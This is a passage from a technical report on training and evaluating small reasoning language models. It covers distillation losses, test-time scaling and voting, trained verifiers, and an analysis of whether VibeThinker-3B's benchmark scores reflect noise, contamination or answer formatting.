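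One proposed remedy compares the student's most likely tokens at positions where the student is unsure, and rewards those that make the teacher more confident about the token that follows. A 7-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 2.57 points higher on six mathematics and code tests than with ordinary on-policy distillation. The gain reached 4.92 points on AIME 2026 with a limit of 39,000 tokens. One risk is that a teacher can be confident about how a wrong solution continues.

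### Training on problems the student fails

When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO gets no training signal, but in on-policy distillation the teacher scores every token even then. Training on hard problems with this method can still lower the student's accuracy. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 904 problems that it solved at most 75% of the time, usually with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Accuracy fell in all eight set-ups they counted, even as the student's token probabilities moved closer to the teacher's.

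The proposed explanation is that a teacher given a wrong solution predicts its continuation. In the tennis-ball example, the "10" after "5 + 5 =" earned a positive reward. If most of the training text already contains an error, many of the rewards will likewise be for continuing a wrong solution.

The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.0078 indicates, because the calculation treats the eight set-ups as independent, although they share a student and most used the 30 problems of AIME 2024. One of the eight was reinforcement learning without a teacher, and another imitated reference solutions. Three repeats of a single set-up changed the score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The same program did help on easier material, raising Qwen2.5-0.5B from 43.6% to 48.2% on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

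Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, sort the problems before training. Their teacher was Qwen3-8B after GRPO, and both models tried each MATH training problem eight times:

| Result before training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Student never succeeds, teacher sometimes does | 23% | 7% |
| Student succeeds, but less often than teacher | 54% | 36% |
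| Student does as well as teacher or better | 23% | 56% |

They skip the problems in the last row. For those that the student never solves they use forward KL, and for the middle row reverse KL. The reason lies in how each divergence changes a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Forward KL pushes it by p_T − p_S. Reverse KL pushes it by

p_S × (log [p_T / p_S] + D)

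where D is the current reverse KL. Suppose the right next token is "Wait", which the teacher gives 50% and the student 0.1%. Forward KL pushes its logit up by 0.499. If D = 1, reverse KL pushes it up by only 0.007, so the student hardly learns to write it.

Ordinary on-policy distillation raised Qwen3-0.6B from 1.0% to 8.9% on four competition exams, and Qwen3-1.7B from 6.1% to 19.6%. The full method, which also updates only selected tokens, had the highest average accuracy of the methods tested at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but its pass@k results were mixed. Forward KL doesn't always work on failed problems, since at least one of the unsuccessful set-ups in *Correcting or Continuing?* used it.

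### Keeping more than one solution

Reverse KL's preference for a single solution shows up in real student models. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) measured it with entropy, −Σ p(v) log p(v), which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. In answers to AIME problems, 18.5% of an 8-billion-parameter teacher's tokens had an entropy of at least 1, compared with 6.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student after distillation.

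They also found that reverse KL gives an unstable training signal when the teacher is uncertain. In a simulation with 80 possible tokens, the student's most likely token changed about 7 times during training when the teacher's probabilities were concentrated, and 84 times when they were spread out.

Their solution keeps reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. (The three-token teacher above has an entropy of 0.78, so it would just miss the cutoff.) These are the gains over ordinary on-policy distillation, in points, averaged over six mathematics tests with eight answers per problem:

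| Student | Average accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base model | +1.16 | +1.37 |
| Qwen3-1.7B base model | +0.99 | +2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B base model | +1.80 | +5.05 |

The gains are larger in pass@8, as expected if the students keep more solutions. The method did less well in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested instruction following by comparing the wording of answers with reference answers. The method beat plain reverse KL with a 120-million-parameter student but lost to it with students of 0.6 and 1.1 billion. Plain reverse KL beat SFT with all three students, by 1.5 to 3 points.

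Li, Shen and colleagues propose a different loss. They split reverse KL into one part that draws the student towards the teacher's favorite tokens and another that spreads its probability out. Their method gives the second part more weight when the teacher is unsure. The student's ideal probabilities become proportional to p_T(v)^α, where

α = λ / (1 − λ) and λ = 1 − H / log V

H is the teacher's entropy and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. When α = 1, the target is the teacher's own distribution. A larger α sharpens that distribution, and a smaller one flattens it.

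This loss had the highest average for all three students, but it probably doesn't work by preserving uncertainty. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, α falls below 1 only if the teacher's prediction is as uncertain as a choice among nearly 400 equally likely tokens. At almost every position, the loss therefore makes the student's predictions more concentrated than the teacher's. That may suit a test of wording better than a task that requires searching for several ways to solve a problem.

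### What theory can guarantee

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, study how close a student can get when it can't represent the teacher exactly. Let R be the reverse KL between a student's whole rollouts and the teacher's. Their guarantees have the form

R(trained student) ≤ C₁ × R(best possible student) + C₂ × log(N/δ) / T

N is the number of candidate students, T is the number of training rollouts, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. More data shrinks the second term but not the first, which reflects the student's limited capacity.

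The constants in the guarantees depend on which of the teacher's probabilities are available. With the probabilities for every token at each position, rollouts from the student and text from the teacher can reach equally good guarantees. With only the probability of the token in the text, as in the Thinking Machines version, learning from the student's rollouts can require far more data than learning from the teacher's text. If the teacher gives the student's token a probability of 1%, that score doesn't show how the other 99% is divided among the remaining tokens, whereas text from the teacher already contains tokens the teacher is likely to produce.

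The usual losses can also favor the wrong student, because they score every candidate on rollouts that earlier versions of the student generated. In the paper's counterexample, a poor student often reaches a situation that a good one would handle badly but almost never encounter. The good student gets a higher loss on the poor student's rollouts, so training keeps the poor one. The proposed algorithm gives less weight to situations that a candidate would rarely reach by itself.

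These results don't show that SFT on fixed traces is as good as on-policy distillation. The guarantee for teacher-written text requires a special algorithm, and R measures similarity to the teacher, which can increase while accuracy falls.

### What it takes to run

The first requirement is access to the probabilities the teacher assigns to the student's text. A service that returns only the teacher's own text is enough for SFT but not for on-policy distillation, so in practice the teacher is usually a model with downloadable weights.

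Losses that use the teacher's full distribution also require moving a lot of data. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the teacher's probabilities for one 10,000-token rollout take up 3 gigabytes. Jin and colleagues keep only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens for forward KL. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes training software that also avoids sending the full distribution and was tested on a 35-billion-parameter model.

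The two models should also divide text into tokens the same way. If "11" is one token for the student and two for the teacher, their probabilities can't be compared token by token. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several methods for mismatched tokenizers, but it is simpler to choose both models from one family. For a small student, this narrows the choice of teacher considerably.

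Finally, the teacher has to run throughout training. This adds relatively little time because the teacher processes a finished rollout in one pass, while the student generates it token by token. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports 868 seconds per training step on two NVIDIA B200 GPUs with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, or about 24 hours for 100 steps. Replacing that teacher with three models, one of them with 8 billion parameters, increased the time by only 20%.

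The student usually needs some SFT before its rollouts are good enough to be worth scoring. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) gives a typical plan for a 4-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The student trains on 20,000 solutions from the teacher, then writes four rollouts for each of 50,000 new problems. The paper adds a comparison to this plan, on short stretches where the loss is high, which makes training take 1.41 times as long.

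## Can a small model make up for its size by computing longer on each problem?

After training, a developer can raise a small model's accuracy by letting it compute longer on each problem. This often works on competition mathematics, but the extra tokens use up much of the saving from using a small model, and they help much less when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires.

### Longer traces and more samples

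The model can write one longer trace or several separate answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two approaches fail in different ways. A model that misreads the problem early in a single trace has to notice and correct the mistake itself. With separate answers, one misreading doesn't affect the rest, but a program has to pick one of the answers.

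Lengthening a reasoning trace helps less as the trace grows. In tests by Silvestri and Cetin, Qwen3-4B solved 45.4% of MATH-500 with up to 512 tokens of reasoning, 67.0% with 1,024, 80.8% with 2,048, 88.0% with 4,096 and 91.4% with 8,192. The first doubling of the limit added 21.6 points and the last added 3.4.

Some long traces are wasted. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-4B that began to overthink after training with a method called Intuitor. Many of its answers ran past a limit of 38,000 tokens, and it scored 52.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 75.8% for the original model.

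### What a long answer costs

As a first estimate, writing a token takes about two calculations per parameter, so the computation an answer needs is proportional to the model's size times the answer's length. A 4-billion-parameter model can therefore write about ten times as many tokens as a 40-billion-parameter model with the same computation.

Small models tend to write more, but the difference varies a lot. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares Qwen3 base models after SFT on the same complex traces. On AIME 2024, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 19,349 tokens and the 14-billion-parameter model 12,705, but the smaller model still used less than half as much computation. When the models were trained with a different loss function, the smaller one wrote shorter answers than the larger one.

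*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and solved 21.5% of the test. A 397-billion-parameter model from the same family, which uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, averaged 26,200 tokens and solved 67.5%. The smaller model therefore used more than twice the computation to solve a third as many problems. However, the researchers chose problems on which answer lengths varied most between models, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary problems.

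On the mathematics part of that test, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 22% of the problems with an average of 27,238 tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 78% with 3,235. At 10 tokens a second, the small model would take about 45 minutes per problem.

Counting only parameters also makes small models look cheaper than they are. For every new token, a model has to read back stored data about all the earlier ones, called the key-value cache. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, include this in their cost formula. For N rollouts of L tokens each, and a short question, it is roughly

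N × (2PL + (r + I)DL²)

P is the number of parameters, D is the cache size per token, and r depends on the model's design. I is the number of calculations the chip can do in the time it takes to read one number from memory. Doubling a rollout's length quadruples the second term, so the total for one rollout of 20,000 tokens is higher than for two of 10,000 combined.

The cache shrinks much less than the model does. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B's cache takes up 3.5 gigabytes, nearly three times as much as the model itself, and Qwen3-32B's takes up 8. A busy server reads the parameters once for thousands of users, so most of its memory traffic comes from reading the caches, and the small model reduces that traffic by only a little over half. On a device with one user, each token requires reading both the parameters and the cache, about 4.7 gigabytes for the small model and 72 for the large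 one, so the small model keeps most of its advantage.

On servers, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was more efficient on AIME 2024 than the 4- and 8-billion versions, even at accuracies below 40%. Below 14 billion parameters, switching to a larger model was better than generating longer traces or more samples. For DeepSeek's distilled models, the threshold was 7 billion. Neither threshold applies to a phone that can't fit the larger model.

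Prices can also favor the larger model. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five cheap models, none of them small in this report's sense, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The best of the five, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, wrote three answers to each problem and chose one. It solved 52 of 60 mathematics problems at $0.176 each, while Opus solved 57 at $0.103 with a single answer. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, about half the regular price, Flash cost slightly less than Opus but was still less accurate.

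### Majority voting

The simplest way to choose among several answers is to take the most common one. If a model answers the problem about Roger's tennis balls five times with 11, 11, 10, 12 and 13, then 11 wins with two votes. (Hariri and colleagues prefer the term plurality voting, because the winner doesn't need more than half the votes.)

Voting helps only if the correct answer is the one the model gives most often. Suppose that a model has one favorite wrong answer and never gives any other:

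| Chance that one answer is correct | Vote of 5 is correct | Vote of 25 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

In the second row, more votes make the result worse, even though 25 answers will almost certainly include a correct one. A high pass@k therefore doesn't guarantee that voting will work. Real models usually do better than this, because their wrong answers differ and split the vote.

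Voting needs at least three answers to improve on one, since two different answers tie. Sometimes it can stop before the model has generated the full number of answers. Hariri and colleagues describe one method that stops when several answers in a row agree, and another that stops when the leading answer is very likely to stay ahead.

### TinyGSM and trained verifiers

A verifier is a model that scores finished solutions. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) uses a generator to write many solutions to each problem and submits the one the verifier scores highest. The verifier learns from sampled solutions, each labeled only by whether its final answer was correct. The models had 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

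In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) made the method work with much smaller models. GPT-3.5 wrote 12.3 million grade-school problems with solutions in Python, and fine-tuning on these raised the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5 from 44.6% to 68.2% on GSM8K. With 32 tries per problem, a model of this size solved 94% of the problems at least once, so the main difficulty was picking the correct solution. Voting didn't help much, because the model could be consistently wrong.

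The group then trained a copy of the generator as a verifier. For each GSM8K training problem, the generator wrote 48 solutions, and the verifier learned to predict which were correct. On the test, the verifier chose among 48 new solutions per problem, and accuracy rose to 81.5%, higher than the 77.4% scored by the teacher, GPT-3.5.

Both models affected the result, but the verifier's size mattered more:

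| Verifier | Generator, 125 million | Generator, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 76.1 | 81.5 |

Not all of the 13-point gain came from extra computation. The verifier also trained on GSM8K's own problems and correct answers, which the generator had never seen directly. Using solutions from several stages of the generator's training also raised accuracy, which was 78.9% with solutions from only one stage.

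A verifier's mistakes matter most on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, and its verifier accepts every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones. Only about 17% of the accepted solutions are correct, no matter how many solutions the model writes.

Programming has a more reliable check, because a computer can run each solution on the examples given in the problem. Yang and colleagues collected three programs per problem from each of their five models. At least one of the three was correct in 457 of 500 cases, and selecting the program that passed the most examples gave a correct one in 453. When the models read the three programs and chose one, they submitted a correct program in only 376 cases, often because they failed to return a choice. In mathematics, where there were no examples to run, having the models choose gave the right answer in 186 of 292 cases. Voting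 gave the right answer in 182 and cost 12–21% less.

### Checking five claims in each rollout

In 2023, Liu and colleagues trained a separate verifier partly because no one had found small models that could check their own work. VibeThinker-3B, released in June 2026, acts as its own verifier. Xu and colleagues at Weibo call the method claim-level reliability assessment. It works like this:

1. The model writes 32 rollouts for the problem.
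2. From each rollout, it extracts the final answer and five claims on which the solution depends.
3. It tries to prove or disprove each claim, and marks it 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails.
4. Each rollout receives a weight equal to the share of its claims that held, raised to the fifth power.
5. The program adds up the weights of all rollouts with the same answer and submits the answer with the highest total.

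The fifth power makes a single failed claim expensive:

| Claims that held | Weight |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.33 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.08 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.01 |

Suppose ten rollouts answer 70, each with one failed claim, and four answer 72 with no failed claims. The first group's weights add up to 3.3 and the second group's to 4.0, so the program submits 72, whereas majority voting would have chosen 70. If every claim in every rollout held, the method would be the same as majority voting.

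The method raised VibeThinker-3B's score from 94.3% to 97.1% on AIME 2026, from 76.4% to 80.6% on IMO-AnswerBench (400 olympiad-level problems), and from 70.2% to 72.9% on GPQA Diamond. The AIME gain is less than one problem out of 30, although the group averaged it over eight runs of the whole procedure. They compared the method only with single answers, not with majority voting over the same 32 rollouts, so it is unclear how much the claims add to ordinary voting.

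This takes at least 32 times as much computation as a single answer, plus the work of extracting and checking 160 claims, though checking short claims takes fewer tokens than rereading whole traces. In a reply to users, WeiboAI wrote that hard problems may need a limit of 60,000 to 100,000 tokens. At 10 tokens a second, one trace of 60,000 tokens takes 100 minutes, and 32 in a row would take more than two days. In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Raschka recommends keeping these scores separate from ordinary pass@1, and the extra computation is one reason to do so.

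### Rewarding shorter correct answers

Because long traces cost so much, several groups have trained small models to be brief. Xu and colleagues did this in an extra round of reinforcement learning on mathematics, after the model had first learned to be accurate. Wrong answers keep their usual reward of 0. A correct answer of length Lᵢ receives

1 + 0.2 × (sᵢ − s̄) / max|sⱼ − s̄|, where sᵢ = 1/Lᵢ

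Here s̄ is the average of s over the correct answers to the same problem, and the maximum is the largest distance of any of them from that average. For three correct answers:

| Length in tokens | s | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.00020 | +0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.00010 | −0.04 |
| 20,000 | 0.00005 | −0.16 |

The changes add up to zero, so the group's average reward stays the same. Even the longest correct answer earns 0.84, far more than a short wrong one. The formula also produces a training signal when every answer in a group is correct, whereas ordinary GRPO produces none. Xu and colleagues don't report how many tokens this saved, and WeiboAI concedes in its reply that the traces are still rather long.

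Liquid AI measured the effect of such training on accuracy. It started from a 1.3-billion-parameter chat model with no special mathematics pretraining and fine-tuned it on about 4.5 million examples. Reinforcement learning then favored shorter correct answers and, when the reasoning reached its limit, forced the model to answer. These are averages over four mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond:

| Liquid AI's 1.3-billion-parameter model | Up to 4,000 tokens | Up to 32,000 tokens |
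|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| After SFT on long traces | 30.1 | 59.9 |
| After training for brevity | 47.0 | 56.9 |

Training for brevity raised scores by 16.9 points under the short limit and lowered them by 2.9 under the long one, which is a good tradeoff for a phone. Part of the gain came from the model finishing more of its answers. Under the short limit, it scored 11.4% on GPQA Diamond before this training, well below chance, and 33.7% after it.

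A much simpler method is to blend two versions of a model. Du and colleagues averaged the parameters of Qwen3-4B-Thinking (weighted 60%) and its non-reasoning counterpart (40%), without any further training. On OckBench's mathematics problems, the average answer length fell from 27,238 tokens to 12,092, while accuracy fell only from 22% to 20%.

### Learning to answer from an unfinished trace

Liquid AI also tried SFT on traces cut to fit within 3,000 tokens. The model's answers became shorter, but it scored no better under the 4,000-token limit and worse under the 32,000-token one.

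Silvestri and Cetin use cut-off traces differently. A frozen copy of the model writes a full trace and an answer. The model being trained sees only a randomly chosen part of that trace, from the beginning, and learns to give the frozen copy's answer anyway. The loss covers only the answer, so the model never practices writing a trace that stops in the middle. That may be why this works better than SFT on shortened traces. These are Qwen3-4B's results before and after training on each kind of problem:

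| Test | Accuracy, up to 256 tokens | Accuracy, up to 8,192 tokens | Tokens per correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.7 → 86.3 | 94.5 → 93.6 | 783 → 247 |
| Countdown | 43.9 → 49.7 | 84.9 → 81.3 | 1,209 → 660 |
| MATH-500 | 26.0 → 35.2 | 91.4 → 91.2 | 2,810 → 1,570 |
| Dolci mathematics | 9.9 → 13.2 | 34.2 → 24.2 | 6,915 → 3,328 |

The traces became shorter although nothing in the loss rewarded brevity. On GSM8K, this barely reduced accuracy. On the Dolci problems, which need the longest traces, the model lost 10 points at the full limit, so the method suits easy problems better than hard ones. The results are also slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best of four checkpoints using the same test problems.

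In their most dramatic result, Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning rose from 56.2% to 87.8% on MATH-500 after training on Countdown. Shorter reasoning probably explains little of this gain, since the model's correct traces stayed about the same length. Microsoft had measured 94.6% for the original model, so the training may have mainly taught it to give its answer in the format that these tests required.

### When more computation doesn't help

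Extra computation can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. The Qwen2.5-3B model that got 11,250 + 50 wrong made the same error each time it redid the sum. If all 32 rollouts contained that error, a majority vote would be unanimous and wrong. Claim checking might fail too, because the same model does the checking.

Sampling also takes a lot of computation on problems that a model almost never solves. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once the easy problems are solved, each additional one often takes exponentially more computation. Voting would usually discard a single correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones, so the extra samples help only when there is a reliable way to check answers, such as running a program.

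Missing facts are another limit. A model that has never learned a boiling point can't work it out by writing more, and one that has learned the wrong value may repeat it in every sample. Claim checking removed about half of VibeThinker-3B's errors on AIME 2026 but only 9% of those on GPQA Diamond, where many questions require scientific knowledge. It removed 18% on IMO-AnswerBench, so difficulty matters as well as knowledge.

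Reasoning can still help a model recall something it has learned. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual recall, every model that could answer with or without reasoning scored higher with reasoning. But when models answered without reasoning, the weaker ones tended to give longer and less precise answers.

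## What do the benchmark scores of small reasoners show?

In June 2026, Xu and colleagues at Weibo reported that VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, about the same as DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. It also scored 80.2% on version 6 of LiveCodeBench. On LeetCode, a programming practice site, 123 of its 128 submissions to recent contests passed every test. Taken at face value, these scores mean that a model small enough to run on a phone matches some of the world's largest models in mathematics and programming.

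### VibeThinker-3B against larger models

OJBench, in the table below, is another set of competition programming problems, on which all of these models score much lower than on LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
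| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | undisclosed | 95.1 | 84.8 | – | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

AIME 2026 is too easy to separate the large models, which all solve more than 90% of the problems. VibeThinker-3B even beats Gemini 3 Pro on it. On OJBench, where no model is close to the maximum score, Gemini 3 Pro beats VibeThinker-3B by 20 points and DeepSeek V3.2 beats it by 10. VibeThinker-3B's 38.6% is still high for its size. Two leading models of 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 25.4% and 38.9%.

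The best models have also improved since these comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro from the table already had successors in June, and Xu and colleagues included those in their LeetCode comparison. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5.

The LeetCode test used eight contests from April 25 to May 31, 2026, with four problems each. VibeThinker-3B wrote four Python programs per problem, making 128 submissions for 32 problems. (The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* mistakenly gives the total as 128 problems.) The model came fourth of 14, with one more passing submission than GPT-5.2 and 12 more than Claude Opus 4.6. Four of its five failures came in a single contest, where seven other models also passed 12 of 16. All eight models probably failed the same problem on every try.

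This ranking doesn't agree well with the other programming tests. GLM-5 came last on LeetCode with 76.6%, although it beat VibeThinker-3B by 16 points on OJBench. The other models' LeetCode results appear to come from the site's public ranking of language models, so those models may have run under different settings.

### The dispute

Many people found the scores hard to believe. *Why Weibo's tiny VibeThinker-3B has the AI world arguing over benchmarks again* (Nuñez, 2026) covered the argument in VentureBeat two days after the technical report was released. When gmays (2026) posted the article on the forum Hacker News, one reader attributed the scores simply to "overfitting", without offering evidence. The suspicion is still reasonable. A model can overfit by memorizing test problems, or by being trained so narrowly on one kind of problem that its skill doesn't carry over to others.

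The comparison scores also call for caution because they don't come from one shared test program. Xu and colleagues collected them from other developers' reports and public leaderboards. Raschka points out that nobody can tell how much each training method contributed to the result. He based his analysis on the technical report, the model card and the model's configuration, not on new tests. The weights are public, so other people can run the tests.

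### How much could be noise?

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on AIME 2024. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the model happens to sample. They report a spread of 5 to 15 points between runs. (They call this a standard deviation, but for 30 independent answers that can't exceed about 9 points, so the upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs.)

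Averaging scores over repeated runs reduces the error slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. For a model that solves 30% of AIME, the standard error of a single run can be as high as 8.4 points. With 30 runs, the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, it is at most 1.5 points.

More runs don't remove the effect of the test settings. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, by up to 8. The hardware mattered too. One 1.5-billion-parameter model's score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even when averaged over several seeds. Another model's score ranged from 19.3% to 23.0% in repeated evaluations on the same cluster.

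The group then retested four models that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning, all starting from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model:

| Model | Published AIME 2024 score | Retested score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 |
| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 36.3 |
| II-Thought | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| OpenRS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 |

DeepSeek's model scored 26.6% in one of the group's own tests, so most of OpenRS3's published gain disappeared. To check whether the remaining gains were real, the group compared each model's results on each problem with those of the model it was trained from. DeepScaleR and FastCuRL were significantly better on many of the tests, but OpenRS3 was not. Published gains of this size can therefore be real, but a small gain measured over a few runs of AIME is weak evidence that a new training method works.

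This problem affects VibeThinker-3B's score much less, because Xu and colleagues averaged 64 answers to each AIME problem. That reduces the error from sampling answers to about half a point. But the exam has only 30 problems, and a different 30 would give a different score. The standard error is up to about 4 points if the 30 problems are treated as a sample of all possible AIME problems. The model scored 91.4% on AIME 2025.

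So its leads of 0.1 points over DeepSeek V3.2 and one LeetCode submission over GPT-5.2 are too small to be meaningful. But noise can't explain its leads over Qwen3.5-4B of 10 points on AIME 2026, 16 on HMMT 2025 (a contest run by Harvard and MIT students) and 18 on LiveCodeBench.

### Could the model have seen the problems?

A high average score is not evidence of reasoning if the model has memorized the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the beginning of a test question. For example, Qwen2.5-7B received "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the original question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. From the same words, Llama 3.1 8B generated a different question.

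The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly after seeing the first 60%:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is strong evidence of contamination, because even an excellent mathematician couldn't guess the exact wording and numbers of an unseen problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems from these incomplete questions. On the two newer tests, which appeared after the Qwen2.5 models, it completed none of the questions.

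Many of the small models in this report started from Qwen2.5, and their developers often tested them on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, for example, started from the smaller version of Qwen2.5-Math, so some of its 83.9% on MATH-500 may come from memorized answers, though the smaller version may have memorized less than the 7-billion-parameter one. Comparisons between training methods that share a starting model are more reliable than the scores themselves, but one method may still bring out memorized answers better than another.

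Wu and colleagues found an extreme case of this. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards, its MATH-500 accuracy still rose noticeably, while Llama gained nothing. Only correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 base models significantly improved scores on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. They attribute this to overfitting, and contamination may also help explain it.

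VibeThinker-3B started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Alibaba released that base model in 2024, so its training data can't include AIME 2025, AIME 2026, HMMT 2025, the 2025 Brown University olympiad or the LeetCode contests. The data could include GPQA Diamond, which dates from 2023, and part of LiveCodeBench, which began collecting problems before the base model came out. Xu and colleagues don't give the dates of the LiveCodeBench problems they used, and Wu and colleagues report signs that Qwen2.5 memorized some of that benchmark. The 80.2% on LiveCodeBench is therefore less reliable than the AIME and LeetCode results.

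Contamination could also enter later, through the fine-tuning data. AIME 2026 took place in February, four months before the model's release. The Weibo group removed training examples that shared n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) with the tests. This catches copies but can miss a paraphrase. If the test asked about Roger's 5 tennis balls and two cans of 3, the filter could let through a problem about Maria's 5 pencils and two boxes of 3. The group also used a program to rewrite existing problems into new training problems, which could accidentally produce such paraphrases.

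There is no evidence that this happened, and the LeetCode result gives good reason to doubt that memory explains much of the model's programming skill. The last of those contests took place two weeks before the technical report. The Decoder writes that training had ended before the contests began, although Xu and colleagues give no end date. A model that had only memorized old solutions would be unlikely to pass 96% of submissions, even though new contest problems often resemble old ones. The AIME 2026 problems had more time to leak, and the best evidence against a leak is that the model also does well on several other recent exams.

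### Learning what the grader expects

A model can also gain many points by learning the expected answer format, without reasoning any better. Many mathematics graders look for the final answer inside a box command, so a model that ends a correct solution with "So Roger has eleven tennis balls" gets no credit. If a model solves 60% of the problems but boxes only half of its correct answers, it scores 30%. Training it to box every answer would double its score.

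Wu and colleagues measured a related effect from chat templates, the fixed markers that chat models use to separate the user's text from their own. Base models haven't been trained with these markers, and adding them lowered the MATH-500 scores of two Qwen2.5 base models by about 20 to 28 points. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it had without the template.

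Some training methods teach the format directly. When He and colleagues turned unsolved problems into new SFT examples, they required each full solution to end with the marker that their reward program checked for. This is sensible, because reinforcement learning would otherwise penalize correct answers that lacked the marker, but some of the improvement may come from the marker. The simplest safeguard would be to report how many answers the grader could read before and after training.

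Better answer formatting can raise a model's score a lot, but only on problems the model can already solve, so it can't explain why VibeThinker-3B gets 94% of AIME right. Format could still affect close comparisons between models. Xu and colleagues used a language model alongside the usual checking program to decide whether mathematics answers were equivalent. This is probably more accurate than using the program alone, but the developers of the other models may have used stricter checks.

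### Does reasoning compress better than knowledge?

Xu and colleagues use their results to propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, a general account of how models store abilities. They argue that solving problems with checkable answers depends on a few reusable procedures, such as searching, checking conditions, correcting errors and combining steps, which could fit into a small number of parameters. Facts are harder to compress because they have less in common. A model that has learned to add can solve millions of addition problems, but it can't work out the boiling point of benzene from that of ethanol.

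The GPQA Diamond scores seem to support this. VibeThinker-3B matches DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on AIME 2026 but trails them by 12 and 22 points, respectively, on GPQA Diamond's graduate-level science questions.

However, Qwen3.5-4B scores 76.2% on GPQA Diamond, 6 points more than VibeThinker-3B. Having a third more parameters can't be the main reason, because size predicts very little among the small models that Xu and colleagues list. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, scores 41.7%, and Olmo-3-Think, with 7 billion, scores only 46.2%. The training data must matter a great deal. VibeThinker-3B's base model specialized in programming and may have learned less science than Qwen3.5-4B did.

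OJBench is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Programs have checkable answers, so a small model should be able to keep up there. Yet VibeThinker-3B's deficit on OJBench is about as large as its deficit on GPQA Diamond:

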